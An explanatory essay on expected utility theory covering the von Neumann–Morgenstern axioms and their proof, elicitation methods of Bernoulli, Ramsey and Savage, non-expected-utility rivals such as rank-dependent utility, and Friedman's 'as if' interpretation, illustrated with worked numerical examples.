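# Acting as if maximising expected utility: what the claim means and how utility functions are elicited from choices

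## Preferences, lotteries and utility functions

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty in economics, philosophy and statistics. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome, and the theory's rule is to choose the option with the highest total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, some writers use the theory to judge how people should choose, and others use it to describe or predict how they do. Hardly anyone consults a list of utilities before acting, so the usual interpretation is that an agent with sufficiently orderly preferences chooses *as if* it were maximising expected utility, whether or not it calculates anything.

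Suppose someone offers Ruth a choice between $30 for certain and the toss of a fair coin that pays $100 for heads and nothing for tails. She takes the $30. The coin pays $50 on average, so Ruth is not maximising her average winnings, but she may still be maximising expected utility. To call her choice utility-maximising is to claim that there are numbers for $0, $30 and $100 such that the number for $30 is larger than the average of the other two. The numbers 0, 0.55 and 1 meet this condition, because 0.55 is more than 0.5.

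The claim has almost no content for a single choice, because some utility function would fit whichever option Ruth chose. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1, taking $30 over the coin toss puts the utility of $30 above 0.5. Had she tossed the coin, a utility of 0.45 would have fitted just as well. The claim has more content when the same utilities must also fit her other choices. If she also passed up $30 for a 40 per cent chance of $100, no assignment would fit both choices, because the second puts the utility of $30 below 0.4.

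### The basic terms

An *outcome* is a thing the agent may end up with, described in as much detail as the analysis needs. Ruth's outcomes are $0, $30 and $100. If the descriptions leave out something the agent cares about, her ranking of the outcomes can change with new information. In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) imagines a person who is going to a picnic and can afford either a tennis racket or a bathing suit. If the outcomes were owning the racket and owning the suit, the person's ranking of them would depend on whether they expected water at the picnic ground. Savage therefore treats the purchases as acts, and uses "consequence", his word for outcome, for things like a refreshing swim with friends, or an afternoon on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. Similarly, if Ruth would regret refusing $30 and then losing the toss,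 "nothing, with regret" and plain "nothing" are different outcomes. Outcomes don't have to be selfish. A person can prefer a gift to charity over a lavish dinner, and the theory treats that preference like any other.

A *lottery* is a list of outcomes and their probabilities, which add to 1. The coin toss is the lottery {$100, 0.5; $0, 0.5}, and the sure $30 is a lottery with one outcome, which has probability 1. An agent's *preference relation* is its ranking of each pair of options, with ties allowed. Ruth prefers the sure $30 to the toss. If she found a sure $25 exactly as good as the toss, she would be *indifferent* between them.

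A *utility function*, written u, assigns a number to each outcome, as 0, 0.55 and 1 do for Ruth. The *expected utility* of a lottery multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the products:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The expected utility of the coin toss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and that of the sure sum is 1 × 0.55 = 0.55.

### Order and distance

An *ordinal* utility function only ranks outcomes. If we only need to represent Ruth's preference for more money over less, the utilities 0, 0.55 and 1 work no better than 0, 0.3 and 1, or 1, 2 and 50. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal. Topaz scores 8 and talc scores 1 because topaz scratches talc, but the size of the gap has no meaning.

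An ordinal utility function is not enough to guide choices among lotteries. If $30 is assigned 0.3 instead of 0.55, the coin toss has the higher expected utility, although the order of the three sums is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Suppose getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella 5, and staying dry without one 10. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4. Utilities must therefore represent more than the order of the outcomes, or an arbitrary relabelling could reverse the theory's recommendation.

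A utility function is *interval* (or *cardinal*) if the relative sizes of the gaps between its values are meaningful. On a thermometer, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, in either Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Choices among certain outcomes show how an agent ranks them, but not how strongly the agent prefers one to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The ranking is the same whether Bangkok is almost as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. Now suppose the traveller can exchange a sure trip to Bangkok for a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Accepting means risking Amsterdam for a chance at Cardiff, so the better Bangkok is, the higher the chance of Cardiff must be before the traveller is indifferent. If that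 chance is three quarters, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Such a scale can also be constructed without lotteries (the encyclopedia cites a method by Alt from 1936), but lotteries are the usual method, and they require only that the agent compare two options.

### The four axioms

Reading "three quarters" as a distance assumes that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility, which is the claim in question. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern justified this assumption with a *representation theorem*, a proof that preferences obeying stated axioms can be described by a function of a stated form. Their axioms concern preferences among lotteries and do not mention utility. Textbooks now usually list four axioms.

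*Completeness* requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Faced with $30 and the coin toss, Ruth must rank one above the other or rank them equally; she cannot have no view. How demanding this is depends on what a preference is. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, then anyone who has to choose satisfies the axiom automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If they are judgements about which option is better, the axiom is much less plausible. Many philosophers doubt, for example, that a rational person must have a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. A common compromise, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, allows gaps in preferences as long as the agent could fill them without violating the other requirements.

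*Transitivity* means that if one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Ruth prefers $30 to the coin toss. If she also prefers the toss to a one-in-five chance of $100, she must prefer $30 to the one-in-five chance. The best-known defence is the *money pump*. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, it will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to exchange C for A, so it ends up with A again but less money. Not everyone accepts the axiom. A buyer may focus on speed when comparing two cars, on safety when comparing the second with a third, and on beauty when comparing the third with the first. The philosopher Larry Temkin is among those who see no reason why three such comparisons should be transitive.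 John Broome, another philosopher, replies that if the comparison changes how the buyer sees a car, the description of the option should include that change, which preserves transitivity.

*Continuity* requires that if one option ranks strictly between two others, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Ruth prefers $30 to a 50 per cent chance of $100, and would presumably prefer a 99 per cent chance of $100 to $30. If her preferences satisfy continuity, there is a chance of $100 between 50 and 99 per cent that she finds exactly as good as $30. A person who would refuse any chance of death for any sum of money violates continuity, because no mixture that includes death is as good to them as staying safe without the money.

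*Independence* is the least obvious of the four axioms. If an agent prefers one lottery to another, it must keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Suppose a second coin toss decides whether Ruth's offer stands, and she gets nothing if it lands tails, whichever option she picked. She now chooses between a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 25 per cent chance of $100. Since she prefers $30 to the original toss, independence requires her to prefer the 50 per cent chance of $30. The rationale is that tails on the second coin leaves her with nothing under either option, so adding that coin gives her no reason to switch. Most rival theories of choice under risk weaken or drop this axiom.

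If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value gives exactly the agent's ranking of lotteries. Conversely, any agent who ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function satisfies all four. So a critic who denies that a reasonable agent must maximise expected utility has to name an axiom that a reasonable agent may break.

### Two orders of explanation

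Expected utility is two centuries older than these axioms, and it was first used to explain preferences rather than derived from them. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954; first published in Latin in 1738), Daniel Bernoulli considers a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal probability. He thought a very poor man who came by the ticket would be wise to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would be unwise not to buy it at that price. The ticket is the same, so the difference must lie in how useful the money is to each man. Bernoulli supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, so dy = b dx/x, where x is wealth, y is utility and b is a constant. Summing these gains makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth.

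Given the utility function, one can calculate which option to choose. Bernoulli's merchant Caius is shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to Petersburg in a season when five ships in a hundred sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles, well above the average loss of 500. Uninsured, Caius has a 95 per cent chance of his other wealth plus 10,000 rubles and a 5 per cent chance of his other wealth alone; insured, he has his other wealth plus 9,200 rubles for certain. The expected utilities are equal when his other wealth is about 5,043 rubles. He should insure if he has less than that and take the risk if he has more. In this version the agent has utilities before choosing and uses them to decide, so an option's higher expected utility is a reason for choosing it.

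Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent has only preferences among lotteries. The theorist derives the utilities after finding that those preferences obey the axioms. Buchak's *Decision Theory* describes the problem this solved. Bernoulli gave everyone the same function of money. It is more natural to let people differ and value things other than money, but then each person's function has to be found, and it is doubtful that people can identify precise utilities by introspection. The theorem makes introspection unnecessary, because preferences between pairs of lotteries are enough to determine the function. The theorist assigns the $30 a higher expected utility because Ruth prefers it, so its higher expected utility is not her reason for taking it.

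So the same utility curve can be interpreted in different ways. If $30 lies more than halfway up Ruth's scale, a follower of Bernoulli will conclude that the first $30 would do more for her than the next $70. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because Ruth might get the same satisfaction from every dollar but dislike risk, and still make the same choices, which would give her the same derived utilities. Whether derived utilities also represent something in the agent's mind is disputed.

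Both versions take the probabilities as given, which suits coin tosses better than everyday decisions. In one of Savage's examples, a cook must decide whether to break a sixth egg, which may be rotten, into a bowl holding five good ones, without being told the odds. Savage proved a theorem for such cases. As Buchak explains, when an agent's preferences among acts obey Savage's axioms, they determine the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities.

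### Choices made and answers given

If utilities come from preferences, it matters how we learn those preferences. An observer infers *revealed preferences* from choices the agent has actually made, while the agent reports *stated preferences*, typically by answering questions about what it would choose. Savage wanted preference to rest on decisions, at least in principle, and objected to settling it by "introspective questions". But decisions are an imperfect guide, because a person who is indifferent still has to pick something. Savage's test for indifference is to add a very small bonus to one option. If Ruth is indifferent between $25 and the toss, adding a cent to either should make her choose it, whereas if she has a real preference, the cent would not change her choice. He conceded that the test is slightly circular, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus.

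Real choices are also expensive to collect, because the experimenter has to supply the prizes, and may have moral or legal duties towards people who stand to lose. Savage saw a deeper problem as well. Suppose a hot man would like a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. If he is offered all three, he takes the swim, which doesn't show how he ranks the other two. Offering him the shower or the beer afterwards doesn't reveal this either, because he would then be choosing between a swim plus a shower and a swim plus a beer. Savage reports a solution from the statistician W. Allen Wallis. The man ranks all three options, the experimenter draws two of them at random, and the man receives whichever of the two he ranked higher. One real decision then reveals the whole order, because a false ranking could lose him something he wants.

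Savage considered a third method, asking people what they *would* do, which he placed between watching what they do and asking how they feel. He called it a compromise between economy and rigour as a way of studying behaviour. It takes little effort and can cover any pair of options, including ones that no experimenter could provide, but people lose nothing by answering wrongly. He thought it was exactly right for people checking their own decisions for consistency.

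### The square-root agent

Ruth's one choice leaves her utility function almost entirely open. For arithmetic it helps to have an agent whose choices are fully specified. Let the *square-root agent* be one whose choices among lotteries paying between $0 and $100 fit the function

u(x) = √x / 10

where x is the payment in dollars. Dividing by 10 gives $0 a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1. An even chance of $100 or nothing has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Since √25 is 5, a sure $25 also has utility 0.5, and the agent is indifferent between the two. A sure $30 has utility of about 0.55, so this agent, like Ruth, takes the $30. It would accept any sure sum above $25 in place of a gamble that pays $50 on average.

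The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer used a square-root utility function in a letter of 1728, which Bernoulli quotes at the end of his paper. Cramer supposed that 40 million ducats give twice the satisfaction of 10 million, as they do if satisfaction is proportional to the square root of the sum. He was trying to price a game in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is 1 ducat if that happens on the first throw, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on without limit. Each possible throw adds half a ducat to the average prize, which is therefore infinite, yet Cramer wrote that no reasonable man would pay even 20 ducats to play. With square-root utility, the game is worth about 2.9 ducats.

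Cramer was describing how sensible people value money, but the definition of the square-root agent concerns only the agent's choices. A cautious person who has never heard of square roots, or a machine that looks up each answer in a table, would meet the definition by making the required choices.

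## How a utility function is derived from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's constructive proof builds a utility function from an agent's preferences among lotteries, then shows that the agent ranks every lottery by the expected value of that function. The proof is simplest when there are finitely many outcomes. We can use the square-root agent as a numerical example if we pretend not to know its formula and look only at which lotteries it prefers.

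### The construction

Completeness and transitivity allow us to line up the outcomes from worst to best. Call the best one b and the worst one z, and give them utilities of 1 and 0. For the square-root agent, b is $100 and z is $0. (If an agent is indifferent among all the outcomes, any constant function represents its preferences and there is nothing left to do.) Now consider the lotteries that can end only in b or z, and write R(p) for the one that gives b with probability p:

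R(p) = {b, p; z, 1 − p}

To use these reference lotteries as a scale, we need to know that the agent always prefers a higher chance of b. Independence guarantees this. For example, the agent must prefer R(0.8) to R(0.6). It prefers b to z, so by independence it prefers R(0.8), which mixes b with z, to the lottery that replaces b with z, which is just z. R(0.6) amounts to a three-quarters chance of R(0.8) and otherwise z, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. R(0.8) can be written as a three-quarters chance of R(0.8) and otherwise R(0.8) again. These two mixtures differ only in the last quarter, where one has R(0.8) and the other has z. Since the agent prefers R(0.8) to z, independence implies that it prefers R(0.8) to R(0.6). The same argument works for any two chances.

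Continuity implies that for any outcome x between b and z, there is a chance p at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and R(p). There is only one such chance, since a higher one would make the lottery better than x and a lower one would make it worse. This chance is the *probability equivalent* of x, and we use it as the utility of x. The square-root agent finds a sure $36 exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of $100, so u($36) = 0.6. It finds a sure $64 as good as an 80 per cent chance of $100, so u($64) = 0.8.

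That gives every outcome a number, but we still have to show that the numbers predict preferences among lotteries. Consider an even chance of $64 or $36. Independence applies to ties as well as to strict preferences, so if we replace a prize with something exactly as good, the new lottery is exactly as good as the old one. Replace the $64 with R(0.8), and then the $36 with R(0.6). The result is a compound lottery, in which a coin toss decides whether the agent gets an 80 per cent or a 60 per cent chance of $100. Its overall chance of $100 is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, so the original lottery is as good as R(0.7). In general, a lottery L that gives x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on is as good as the reference lottery in which the chance of b is

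p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

This sum is the expected utility of L.

We can now compare any two lotteries by translating both into reference lotteries. An even chance of $100 or $9 pays $54.50 on average, $4.50 more than the even chance of $64 or $36. But the agent finds $9 only as good as a 30 per cent chance of $100, so the first lottery translates into R(0.65), while the second translates into R(0.7). The agent prefers R(0.7) to R(0.65), so by transitivity it must prefer the second lottery, despite its lower average payment. For any lotteries L and M, the agent prefers L to M exactly when L has the higher expected utility, which completes the proof.

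Collapsing the two stages of the compound lottery into one assumes that the agent cares only about the final chance of each outcome, not about how many steps lead to it. Some authors build this assumption into the definition of a lottery. Others, including Stefánsson in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, list it as a fifth axiom, *reduction of compound lotteries*. In his example, one lottery pays £5,000 if a fair coin lands heads three times in a row, and another pays £5,000 if someone draws the only yellow ball from an urn that also holds seven white ones. The chance of winning is one in eight in both lotteries, so the agent must be indifferent between them, even if it would enjoy the suspense of the coin tosses. The axiom therefore excludes any liking or dislike for gambling as such, and von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted that their framework could not consistently express one.

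Starmer (2004) explains in *Friedman's Risky Methodology* that completeness, transitivity and continuity are enough to give every lottery a number that matches its place in the agent's ranking. If independence also holds, this number is a sum of utilities weighted by probabilities.

The construction measures utilities by assuming that the agent values lotteries at their expected utility, which may seem circular. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as the quantity whose expected value it makes sense to calculate. The textbook chapter *Preference* replies that measuring any hidden quantity requires an assumption about how it relates to what we observe. The assumption can also turn out to be false. If an agent's preferences violate one of the axioms, no assignment of numbers will fit them all.

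### Why only the zero and the unit are arbitrary

We chose the utilities 1 and 0 for b and z. Suppose someone else constructs a function v, whose expected value also gives the agent's ranking of lotteries. The agent is indifferent between x and R(u(x)), so v must give them the same expected value:

v(x) = u(x)v(b) + (1 − u(x))v(z) = [v(b) − v(z)]u(x) + v(z)

The term in square brackets is the same for every x, and it is positive because b is better than z. So v is u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This is a *positive affine transformation*, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

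Conversely, every positive affine transformation of u represents the same preferences. If v(x) = ku(x) + c, with k positive, the expected value of v for any lottery is k times its expected utility under u, plus c, because the probabilities add to 1. Since k is positive, the lotteries stay in the same order. If we give $0 a utility of 20 and $100 a utility of 70, the square-root agent's utility for $36 changes from 0.6 to 50, which is still 60 per cent of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top.

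This proof compares u only with functions used in the same formula, probability times utility. Other formulas that use different functions can fit the same preferences.

The two outcomes that fix the scale don't have to be the best and the worst. Suppose a has utility 0, b has utility 1, and c is better than both. We look for the lottery between a and c that is exactly as good as b. If it gives c with probability p, then 1 = p × u(c), so u(c) = 1/p. For example, if an even chance of c or a is exactly as good as b for certain, c has a utility of 2. If c is instead worse than both, we look for the lottery between c and b that is exactly as good as a. If it gives c with probability p, then u(c) = −(1 − p)/p.

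### What the function predicts

In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used this kind of extension to design a test of expected utility theory. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, works through it with an agent who gives two answers:

- $600 for certain is exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of $1,000 and otherwise $500.
- $1,000 for certain is exactly as good as a 0.2 chance of $10,000 and otherwise $500.

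We can set u($500) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1. The first answer then gives u($600) = 0.6. The second gives 1 = 0.2 × u($10,000), so u($10,000) = 5. Neither answer could have refuted the theory, but together they yield a testable prediction about a third choice. A lottery with a 0.12 chance of $10,000 and otherwise $500 has an expected utility of 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, the same as $600. So the agent must be indifferent between that lottery and $600 for certain. Friedman and Savage wrote that if it isn't, the hypothesis that it maximises expected utility is false.

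We can reach the same prediction without mentioning utility. The agent is indifferent between $600 and a 0.6 chance of $1,000, and between $1,000 and a 0.2 chance of $10,000. Substituting the second lottery into the first gives a 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 chance of $10,000. This step relies on transitivity, independence and reduction, so an agent who fails the test has broken at least one of them, but we can't tell which from the test alone.

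The axioms mostly require choices to be consistent with each other, and Starmer doubts that people in ordinary life often face the combinations of choices needed to check this. Few people face all three decisions in Friedman and Savage's example, so researchers usually have to test the theory by asking people the questions.

### Recovering probabilities as well

All these lotteries have stated probabilities, but many real options don't. Suppose Ruth would rather have a sure $30 than a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow. We can't tell from this choice alone whether she thinks rain is unlikely or places little value on the extra $70.

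The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to separate them in "Truth and Probability", drafted in 1926, well before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. His method begins by using only the agent's preferences to find an event that the agent treats as a fair coin. The agent must not care about this event for its own sake, and Ramsey called such events *ethically neutral*. *Preference* gives the example of the number of stars being even.

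Take two outcomes, g and h, with g the better one. Offer the agent a choice between "g if the number is even, h if it is odd" and "h if it is even, g if it is odd". An agent that thought an even number more likely would want the better prize on even, and one that thought it less likely would want the better prize on odd. If the agent is indifferent, and q is its probability for an even number, then

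q u(g) + (1 − q)u(h) = q u(h) + (1 − q)u(g)

This simplifies to (2q − 1)(u(g) − u(h)) = 0. The second bracket can't be zero, because g is better than h, so q must be ½. We have learned one of the agent's probabilities without knowing how much better g is than h.

The event has to be neutral because otherwise it might change what the prizes are worth. Suppose the event is a victory for the agent's football team and g is a champagne dinner. The dinner may be worth more after a victory than after a defeat, in which case indifference between the two bets wouldn't show that the agent thinks the team is as likely to win as not.

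Ramsey can use the substitute coin to construct the utility scale by halving. Let u(h) = 0 and u(g) = 1. An outcome m that is exactly as good as "g if even, h if odd" has a utility of ½. One that is exactly as good as "m if even, h if odd" has a utility of ¼, and further halving makes the scale as fine as we need. Outcomes better than g can go on the same scale. If the agent is indifferent between "h if even, e if odd" and "m if even, g if odd", the two bets must have equal expected utility, so u(e) = 1½.

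Finally, the utilities reveal the agent's other probabilities. Let X be any event, and let s be a sure outcome that the agent finds exactly as good as "x if X happens, y if it doesn't". Then

probability of X = (u(s) − u(y)) / (u(x) − u(y))

If the square-root agent finds $9 exactly as good as a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and nothing otherwise, its probability of rain is (0.3 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.3.

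The method requires the agent to have a neutral event that it considers exactly as likely as not, and an outcome exactly halfway in value between any two others. According to *Preference*, it is hard to see why rationality should require either. Ramsey never gave a full proof, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* develops a theorem that doesn't need neutral events. The bets can also be so strange that offering them would change the beliefs we are trying to measure. Someone who was really offered peace in Syria if the number of stars is even, and the ability to play the piano if it is odd, could infer that one of the two was about to come true.

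Savage derived a utility function from preferences in a different way. In his theory, the agent ranks *acts*, and an act assigns an outcome to each *state*, a possible way for the world to be. We can then infer from the agent's bets which events it considers more probable. If Ruth would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize, she considers rain more probable than snow. One of Savage's seven postulates requires her preference between the two bets to stay the same whatever the prize is.

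This only ranks events, so Savage needed a way to turn the ranking into numbers. Another postulate implies that the agent can divide the states as finely as it likes. Ten tosses of a coin have 1,024 possible sequences. If Ruth considers all of them equally likely, each has a probability of 1/1,024. If she would rather bet on rain than on a set of 300 sequences, but prefers a bet on 301 sequences to a bet on rain, her probability of rain is between 0.293 and 0.294. Longer runs of tosses narrow the range further. Once every event has a probability, every act is a lottery. Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, describe von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a major step in the rest of the proof. The agent's probabilities are unique, and its utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

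Savage's counterpart to independence is the *sure-thing principle*, which requires an agent comparing two acts to ignore the states in which both lead to the same outcome. A further postulate requires that the value of an outcome not depend on the state in which the agent receives it. This is restrictive, since a family's income may matter more or less if its main earner has died.

Savage's theory also requires the agent to rank acts that nobody could perform. In one of Schmeidler and Wakker's examples, a person has three available acts, with eight states and four outcomes. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to assign an outcome to each state, and the agent must rank them all. Some of Savage's postulates also don't follow from maximising expected utility. The theory requires the states to be infinitely divisible, so an agent that recognised only eight of them could maximise expected utility and still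 violate it. Schmeidler and Wakker think this matters little in practice, as long as the agent's preferences *could* be extended to satisfy the postulates. A market trader deciding whether to order ice cream can estimate the chance of good weather and the utilities of the possible profits and losses, without ranking thousands of imaginary acts.

### Dropping the axioms one at a time

An agent that violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms needs a different description, which depends on the axiom.

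The mathematician Robert Aumann, who studied this question in 1962, thought completeness the most questionable of the axioms. As Stefánsson reports, he doubted that rationality requires anyone to compare lotteries they will never face. An agent whose preferences are incomplete but satisfy the other axioms has a *set* of utility functions. It prefers one lottery to another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher expected utility. Suppose Ruth's set contains all the functions with u($0) = 0, u($100) = 1 and u($30) between 0.5 and 0.6. She prefers $30 to a 40 per cent chance of $100, and a 70 per cent chance to $30, but has no preference between $30 and a 55 per cent chance. She isn't indifferent between those last two options. If she were, adding a cent to one would make her prefer it, which is Savage's test. But even with the extra cent, some of her functions would still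 give the $30 a higher expected utility, and others the gamble.

Without transitivity, there may be no way to give each lottery a score so that preferred lotteries score higher. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. Some theories of the kind that Fishburn (1988) surveys in *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory* therefore score pairs of lotteries, with a positive score if the agent prefers the first and a negative score if it prefers the second.

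The usual objection to such an agent is that a trader could use it as a money pump, but *Risk*, a later chapter of the same textbook as *Preference*, shows that the simplest pump works only if the agent fails to look ahead. Suppose the agent has C and knows it will be able to pay a penny to exchange C for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C. It can foresee that the last exchange would leave it with C and three pence poorer. So it stops at B, which it prefers to C even at the cost of a penny.

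A different sequence of offers does exploit this agent. It can pay a penny now to secure A. If it declines, it can take B for nothing, and if it declines again, it can choose freely between A and C. Reasoning backwards, it knows that it would choose C at the end, so it would take B at the second step. It therefore pays the penny for A at the first step, even though it could have had A for free by declining twice and then choosing A.

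When continuity fails, the agent may have *lexical* priorities, where the second consideration counts only when the first is tied, as in alphabetical order. The person who would refuse any chance of death for any sum of money is an example. If death has a utility of 0 and being alive with an extra £10 has a utility of 1, being alive without the £10 must have a utility below 1, say 0.999. A gamble with a 0.9995 chance of the £10, and otherwise death, then has a higher expected utility than refusing it, yet the person would refuse. The same problem arises for any number below 1. No single utility function fits these preferences, but two in order of priority do. The person first compares the chances of survival, and considers the expected utility of the money only if those chances are equal.

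Few people choose this way. Stefánsson observes that those who say they would refuse the gamble would probably cross a street to pick up a £10 note, which slightly raises their chance of being killed by a car. Money would almost never affect the decisions of an agent with strict lexical priorities, because almost any two actions differ at least minutely in their risk of death.

Dropping independence has produced the largest family of rivals. If the other axioms hold, every lottery still has a value that matches its place in the ranking, but that value no longer has to be the expected utility. In *rank-dependent utility*, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, the agent transforms the probabilities before using them. For a lottery that gives x with probability p and otherwise y, where x is the better outcome, the value is

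V = w(p)u(x) + (1 − w(p))u(y)

The function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. If w(p) = p for every p, V is the expected utility. Otherwise the agent chooses as though the stated probabilities were larger or smaller than they are, which is called *probability weighting*.

Ruth can now violate independence. Suppose her utilities for $0, $30 and $100 are still 0, 0.55 and 1, with w(0.5) = 0.4 and w(0.25) = 0.25. She values the coin toss for $100 at 0.4 and the sure $30 at 0.55, so she takes the $30. If a second coin halves both chances, she values a 50 per cent chance of $30 at 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 and a 25 per cent chance of $100 at 0.25. She switches to the $100, as many people do in similar experiments. Under expected utility, the values would have been 0.275 and 0.25, and she would have stayed with the $30.

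Caution can also come from w rather than from the shape of the utility function. If every dollar has the same utility for an agent and w(0.5) = 0.25, the agent finds the coin toss as good as a sure $25, just as the square-root agent does.

When a lottery has more than two outcomes, transforming each probability separately can make an agent prefer a lottery that is plainly worse. With Ruth's weights, a 50 per cent chance of $100 has a value of 0.4. If half of that chance were replaced with a chance of $99.99, the two 25 per cent chances would each have a weight of 0.25, and the total value would rise to nearly 0.5, although the change could only lose her a cent. Quiggin avoids this by ranking the outcomes from best to worst and transforming the chance of doing *at least* as well as each one, which is why the theory is called rank-dependent. The $100 then has a weight of w(0.25) = 0.25 and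 the $99.99 has a weight of w(0.5) − w(0.25) = 0.15, so the total value is just under 0.4. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman adopted the same approach in their 1992 theory, which, as *Rediscovering Risk* notes, allows different weights for gains and losses.

Savage's theory can be changed in a similar way, although it has no stated probabilities to transform. Schmeidler and Wakker describe versions in which the agent's probabilities need not be additive, so its probabilities for "rain" and "no rain" might both be 0.4. Such an agent would be reluctant to bet on either side.

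Whether a rational agent may violate independence is still disputed. Starmer sets out the economist Paul Samuelson's classic defence of independence. Two goods that a person consumes together can affect each other's value, but a person receives only one of a lottery's prizes, so one prize should not affect the value of another. *Risk* discusses a counterexample from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She slightly prefers giving it to Ben over giving it to Abbie, but she would most like to toss a coin for it, because that is fairer. Independence forbids this, because if she prefers giving the treat to Ben over giving it to Abbie, she must also prefer giving it to Ben over tossing a coin.

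Rank-dependent utility can't account for the mother's preference for a coin toss, since w(p)u(x) + (1 − w(p))u(y) is an average of the two utilities and can't be higher than both. Describing the outcomes more fully can account for it. "Abbie gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abbie gets the treat because her mother chose her", and it can have a higher utility. The mother's preferences then satisfy independence, but only because the outcomes now include how she chose.

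## What "as if" says about the agent's mind

The theorem derives Ruth's utility function from her preferences, but it doesn't explain how she decides. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage thought economists could leave that question open. Their 1948 paper used expected utility theory to explain why the same people buy insurance and also gamble. They proposed a utility curve for wealth under which a person avoids risk over some ranges and seeks it over others. They expected readers to object that nobody consults a "wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance.

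They replied, in a passage Starmer quotes at length, that the theory is only a claim that, in a certain class of decisions, people choose *as if* they had worked out each option's expected utility from the correct odds. It is not a claim that people calculate expected utilities, and they weren't sure what such a claim would mean or how anyone could test it. They held that the only test of the theory is whether it predicts those decisions accurately enough, so what people say about their own reasoning is irrelevant, as is anything psychologists might discover about it.

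In a 1953 essay, Friedman illustrated the idea with an expert billiard player. He suggested that we could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the formulas for the best paths, judges every angle by eye and calculates almost instantly. Friedman didn't think players do any of this. He trusted the prediction because a player who couldn't get much the same results by other means wouldn't be an expert. The player may say that he "just figures it out" and then rub a rabbit's foot to make sure, but this is irrelevant to the hypothesis.

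The example works partly because we already know the player is good. Friedman offered a similar reason to expect firms to behave as if they maximised their returns. Firms that come close, whether by calculation, habit or luck, prosper and grow, while the others lose money and eventually close. It is harder to find a similar selection process for people choosing among lotteries, because a household that buys the wrong insurance doesn't usually disappear as a failed firm does.

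### Predictions in new conditions

Friedman accepted that as-if hypotheses have limits. A compact ball dropped from a roof falls as if it were in a vacuum, but a feather doesn't, and neither does a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet. He thought the hypothesis had to include a statement of where the formula works. Physicists can work out some of the limits in advance because they have a more general theory that accounts for air resistance. Without that theory, they could find the limits only by experiment.

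Friedman also gave the example of leaves on a tree, which are denser where there is more sun, as if each leaf had sought out the sunniest free position and could move there at once. He thought this hypothesis would predict the density of leaves well, but he preferred the explanation that sunlight makes leaves grow, because it belongs to a theory that covers many more cases. If someone builds a wall that shades half the tree, the as-if hypothesis, read literally, predicts that the leaves will have moved by the afternoon, while the growth hypothesis predicts a slow change over the following seasons. Both make the same predictions about trees that have stood undisturbed for years, so we can't use those trees to decide which hypothesis to trust after the wall goes up.

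The same problem arises with choices. The square-root agent's formula covers payments up to $100. If we extend it to $400, that sum has a utility of 2, so an even chance of $400 or nothing should be as good as $100 for certain. This may be a sensible prediction about a person who values money that way. But a machine that looks up each answer in a table also counts as a square-root agent, and if its table has no entry for $400, we can't use its past choices to predict what it will do.

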